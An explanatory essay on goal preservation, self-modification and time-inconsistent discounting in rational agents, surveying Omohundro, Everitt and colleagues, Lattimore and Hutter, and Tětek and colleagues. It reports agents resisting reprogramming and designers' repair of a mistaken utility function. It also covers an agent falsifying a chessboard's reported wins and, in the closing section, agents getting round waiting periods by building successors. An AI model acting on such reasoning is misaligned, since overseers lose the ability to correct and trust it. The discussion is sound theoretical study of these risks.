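The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect its goals. A successor will work towards the agent's current goals if it shares them, but probably not otherwise, so keeping those goals is nearly always the best choice by the agent's current standards. Kosoy's defence of freezing a reward function relied on the same reasoning.

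*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a post on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that someone wants to reprogram to play checkers as well. Suppose the robot has time for 1,000 more games. If it splits them equally, it plays only 500 games of chess, and the 500 games of checkers have no value under its present goal, so it resists the change.

The same robot would welcome a faster chess algorithm because it would help in every later game. But if a mistake during installation altered the robot's goals, the harm would also persist through all those games. In the short lecture *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) infers that such systems will study themselves closely and write their goals down explicitly before they change anything.

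He allows three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that rewards it for having a different one. It might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to use. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponents to deter them, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. The later post adds agents under pressure, such as a poor one that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, or a defeated one that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In every case but the first, the agent still follows the usual reasoning, because it changes its goals only when keeping them would make them harder to achieve.

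### What the agent must foresee

Omohundro assumes that the agent knows what a change to itself will do and judges the result by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens if either assumption fails.

In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step, an action and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. In another version, it chooses its next utility function, which determines its policy. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a constant factor γ, the same quantity as δ in earlier sections. The most total discounted utility it can expect is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95.

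Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Judges a future step by | Expects its later actions to come from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Doesn't care whether it modifies itself, so may do so by accident |
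| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it installs | Makes only changes that its present utility function does not count as losses |

For the realistic agent, the value of acting and installing a policy π′ is

E[ u(h) + γ·V(h, π′) ],

where u is its present utility function, h is the history after the action, and V is the expected value of everything that follows if π′ makes the next choice, still measured by u.

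The theorem is that if the agent's first policy maximises this value, every policy it later installs will also choose the best actions by the *first* utility function. A policy that would act badly after some observation has a strictly lower expected value than the present one, because every observation has a positive probability in the model. An agent that maximises expected value therefore won't install it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas this theorem applies to every optimal policy.

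The theorem also requires that the utility function and the agent's beliefs about the world don't depend on the modifications. The designer therefore doesn't have to punish self-modification, and the agent can still speed up its own code.

For example, a chess program might discover a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug and stop caring about chess. A realistic agent would realise that it would then play worse, so it would keep its current utility function. The theorem doesn't rule out the realistic agent tampering with the chessboard program to make it report false wins, since that changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function.

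The ignorant agent resembles Strotz's naive planner, and the realistic agent resembles his sophisticated one. But the realistic agent can influence its later choices, because it selects the policy that will determine them.

### An objection about timing

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it takes those means while it has the goal and no longer needs to afterwards.

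A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* objects using a version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and must keep the goal to get one. The paper replies that she never fails at a goal while she still has it.

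Another participant writes the difference in symbols. An agent can maximise the sum of V₀(s_t), which values each future state s_t by the goal it has today, or the sum of V_t(s_t), which values each state by the goal it will have then. He thinks the second kind of agent would immediately give itself easy goals, like the hedonistic agent. The paper's author replies that the argument is only that agents would make no mistake about means if they changed their goals, not that they *will* change them.

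This objection doesn't refute Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the agent evaluates the future by its current goal. But if rationality doesn't require this, an agent's skill at achieving its goals isn't enough to show that it will keep them. We would also need to know how its designers built it.

### Discount rates that change with age

The theorem takes the discount factor as fixed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow it to change as the agent gets older. Let d_k(t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward on date t. They prove that the agent will always keep its plans if and only if, at every age k, there is a constant α_k such that

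d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for every date t from k onwards.

At each age, the weights on the remaining dates must therefore be the original weights, all multiplied by the same number, for the same reason as in Strotz's argument.

Strotz's result follows if we add his assumption that weights depend only on delay. Without it, a person's discount rate can change with age and her choices can still be consistent, provided that she uses the same timetable of rates whenever she plans. The woman who discounted at 8% a year when she was 30 and 2% when she was 60 was inconsistent because at 30 she applied the 8% to all thirty years. If at 30 she had instead used 8% only for the years up to 35 and 2% after that, the 33,200 she could have at 60 would have been worth about 13,500 to her. She would then have invested the 10,000, and she would have agreed with that choice at every later age.

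An agent that cares equally about everything until a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, is also consistent, but one that always cares only about the next two steps is not. Lattimore and Hutter put the second kind of agent in an environment where it can collect a single reward at any time, worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 collects it at the fourth step, when it is worth ⅘.

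#### When near-consistency is enough

An agent might be very slightly inconsistent because of rounding errors. Lattimore and Hutter measure the resulting regret by the agent's first discount function, as the value of its original plan minus the value of what it actually does. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T).

Here D(j, k) is the total difference between the weights the agent uses at ages j and k for the dates still ahead, and T is the date after which the original plan yields at most ε more. If all these differences are small enough, the regret is small.

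However, the differences add up. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the discount functions at any two ages differ by only δ (here a small number), yet the regret grows almost in proportion to δ times the number of steps.

An agent with a fluctuating discount rate is usually far from consistent. At 5% a month, with a weight of 1 on a reward today, the weights on this month and all future months add up to about 20.5. Changing the rate to 5.1% changes the weights by a total of about 0.4, but changing it to 10% changes them by about 10. If the rate moves between 5% and 10% every few months, the theorem's bound soon exceeds everything the agent could lose, so it no longer guarantees anything.

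An agent that knows how its discount function will change can treat its later selves as opponents in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward it values at 8 now, or let its next self choose between two options that the current self values at 9 and 5. The next self would choose the option the current self values at 5, so the current self takes the 8. If it could rewrite its next self to choose the other option, it could get the outcome it values at 9.

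### Rewriting a hyperbolic curve

A hyperbolic discounter has a strong reason to modify itself, because it can predict that its later selves will abandon its plans. In the forum post *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) claims that such an agent would fix its discount curve to one calendar date if it could modify itself perfectly. Its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

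Suppose it values a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + αt), and fixes the curve today. After a time s, it no longer starts again at the steep part. The weight on a reward a further time t away, relative to one available immediately, is now

(1 + αs) / (1 + α(s + t)),

and its discount rate for the near future has fallen from α to α/(1 + αs). This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, because the weights on the remaining dates have kept their original ratios.

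The table shows how the agent would value $200 in two years, with α = 1 and time in years. The agent accepts $100 now if it values the later $200 at less than $100.

| Years since it fixed the curve | Discount rate for the near future | Value of $200 in two years | It prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $67 | $100 now |
| 1 | 50% | $100 | neither |
| 2 | 33% | $120 | to wait |
| 6 | 14% | $156 | to wait |
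| 19 | 5% | $182 | to wait |

Without the rewriting, every row would be the same as the first. The agent becomes steadily more patient, although nothing has persuaded it that patience is better. It is carrying out what an impatient agent wanted for the distant future. It makes an exception for the near future, when it still takes the $100 if that is available on the day of the rewriting or during the following year.

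A (β, δ) discounter that could modify itself would keep the extra weight on immediate rewards for today only and discount exponentially from tomorrow. Ericson and Laibson's reluctant exerciser would therefore nap today and exercise every day afterwards.

abramdemski describes another way to remove the inconsistency, in which the agent stops trying to control its later selves and accepts that they will discount as steeply as it does now. He thinks that people could settle on almost any level of patience, from long-term planning to living for the moment. He also suggested that people become less hyperbolic with age because they dislike being inconsistent, but in the comments he doubted both this explanation and the evidence for it. The argument about the perfect self-modifier doesn't depend on either.

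If an agent with a fluctuating *exponential* discount rate fixed its weights, it would keep the rate it had that day and would not grow more patient afterward.

### How small errors grow

Real agents don't always find the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine what happens to Everitt and colleagues' result when the agent is only nearly rational. They compare an agent that optimises perfectly but has some wrong information with one that has the right information but sometimes chooses a slightly suboptimal action.

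A perfect optimiser with a fixed wrong discount factor can lose only a bounded amount, and the bound is the same at every step. It consistently pursues a slightly wrong aim and has no reason to install a successor with a different aim. The same is true if its utility function or its beliefs are slightly wrong.

A bounded loss can still be large. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 a step and the agent uses 0.95, the formula in the paper allows a loss of about 75 out of a possible 100, because the agent may choose good results for about thirteen steps and poor ones forever after. If the correct factor is 0.951 instead, the agent can lose at most about 0.3 out of 20.

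The result for an agent that makes errors of size ε is more alarming. Its choice at the start is worth at most ε less than the best one, by its own discounted reckoning. If its later policies cause a loss of L at step t, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1)·L at the start. It therefore stays within the permitted error as long as γ^(t−1)·L is no more than ε, and the expected loss at step t can be as large as

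min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The second term is the maximum possible loss. The table uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, so this maximum is 20.

| Largest loss from this step onwards | Step 1 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of size 0.01, with self-modification | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Utility function wrong by 0.01 at every step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discount factor 0.95 when 0.951 is correct | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

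Tětek and colleagues show that the first row is nearly attainable. Their agent has two actions, one of which earns 1 at every step. Each policy installs the next one, and with these numbers the first 149 or so policies choose the rewarded action and all later ones choose the other. The agent then earns nothing for ever, but this lowers its expected value at the start by at most 0.01. An agent that discounts more steeply can deteriorate sooner. With γ = 0.9, the loss can reach its maximum, which is now 10, after about 67 steps.

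If the agent couldn't modify itself and came within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation, it would never lose more than 0.01. When the gap ε is zero, the loss disappears, which recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem with probability one, though not in every conceivable history.

These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would perform so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human operator corrects it. The agent has also lost almost nothing by its first self's discounted standard. The deterioration matters only to someone who cares about step 150 for its own sake, as a designer might if they had introduced the discount factor just to make the calculations manageable. Lattimore and Hutter's reassuring bound does not contradict this result, because it measures regret from the first step.

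### If the rate fluctuates

None of these results describes an agent whose discount rate varies at random, so what follows is inference. Judged by its mean rate, such an agent chooses correctly on most occasions and errs on others, so it is more like the agent with errors in its choices than like the perfect optimiser, whose discount factor is wrong but never changes. But its errors are random, and a single one can be much larger than any small ε. Tětek and colleagues say that random errors that are small on average but have a substantial variance would need a different analysis.

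In the earlier example, the agent chooses between 100 now and 110 in a month, and its discount rate has a mean of 5% a month and a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose it will face this choice every month forever, starting next month. If it never modifies itself, its lapses cost it about 16.5 in present value, discounted at its mean rate, as calculated earlier.

Now suppose the agent can fix its rate permanently today. By Omohundro's reasoning it should, since its later selves will otherwise act on rates that it doesn't share. There is an 82% chance that today's rate is below the break-even rate of 9.5%, and the agent will then always wait for the 110. There is an 18% chance that the rate is above it, and the agent will then take the 100 every month forever, losing about 90. The average loss is still 16.5, but it now comes entirely from the 18% of cases in which the agent fixes a high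 rate. By the same goal-preservation argument, an agent that has fixed a high rate will want to keep it.

The agent also has more to gain from the rewriting on unusual days. At a rate of 5%, it values control over its later choices at about 16.5, because it disagrees with only a few of them. At 15%, it would want to take the 100 every time, so it disagrees with 82% of its later choices and values control at about 27. On a very patient day, with a rate of 2%, it values control at about 71. If the rewriting cost 20, the agent would not do it at its usual rate, but only when its rate was below about 4.5% or above 13%.

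#### One extreme draw

The agent accepts some offers only when it is extraordinarily impatient. Suppose it can take 100 now in exchange for giving up 20 a month forever, starting next month. At its mean rate, the payments it gives up are worth 390, so accepting would be a very bad choice. It accepts only when its rate exceeds about 18% a month, which happens on 0.4% of draws if the rates are normally distributed.

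If the agent could cancel the deal, it would do so at the next ordinary draw. If it can't, a single extreme draw is enough to bind it, and the risk accumulates with each draw. With independent monthly draws, the formula for repeated exposure gives about a 39% chance that the agent accepts within ten years.

That figure is very sensitive to how common extreme rates are. If the rates have a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 2.6% of them are high enough, and the probability within ten years is about 96%. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the probability is below 0.2% for either distribution. The measurements of people's discount rates suggested a spread closer to the smaller one, but they provide little evidence about rare extremes, and an artificial agent's rate could vary much more or not at all.

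The same reasoning applies to goals. If an agent's goals fluctuate and it can make one of them permanent, it could be left with a strange goal for good after a single unusual day on which that goal seemed worth keeping. We can't calculate the loss in the same way, because there may be no common scale for comparing the earlier and later goals.

### Waiting periods and repeated confirmation

The obvious protection is to make the agent confirm any irreversible change on a second occasion. If its discount rate is drawn independently each time, the chance that it is impatient enough to accept the bad deal is 0.4% on one occasion and about one in 60,000 on both.

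The second occasion has to come late enough for the agent's discount rate to have changed. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance each day of keeping the previous day's rate. If it has to confirm the deal the next day, the chance that it accepts both times is still 0.37%. If it has to wait 30 days, the chance is about 0.019%.

Confirmation also blocks good changes. Suppose the agent can pay 100 for an improvement that will bring it 10 a month forever. At the agent's mean discount rate, the improvement is worth about 195, but the agent refuses it on the 18% of occasions when its rate is above 9.5%. The table shows the effect of different rules when the rate is drawn independently each time.

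| Rule | Accepts the good change | Accepts the bad deal |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 82% | 0.4% |
| Two decisions, both in favour | 67% | 1 in 60,000 |
| Five decisions, all in favour | 37% | practically never |
| Five decisions, at least three in favour | 95% | less than 1 in a million |

A majority rule is therefore much better than requiring unanimity. It accepts the good change more often than a single decision would, because an occasional impatient day no longer determines the outcome. But it takes longer. If the decisions had to be a month apart, the agent would lose several months' benefit from a good change, and it might miss an offer that expired or fail to respond to an emergency.

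Averaging over several days can't correct a fault that is present every day. If the agent is too impatient on average, or its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will vote against the correction each time. Everitt and colleagues describe this problem in their realistic agent, which resists its designers' attempts to repair a mistaken utility function. They add that an agent meant to learn its values over time may prefer to stop learning, and one meant to explore may modify itself to stop exploring.

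The agent might also remove the waiting period. In his lecture, Omohundro argues that a capable system will treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve, for example by building a second agent to do what it can't do itself. An agent with a fluctuating discount rate has good reason to keep the waiting period on an ordinary day, but would want to get around it on a day when it draws an extreme rate. The waiting period would therefore have to apply to changes to the rule itself and to any successors the agent builds, and someone outside the agent may have to enforce it.
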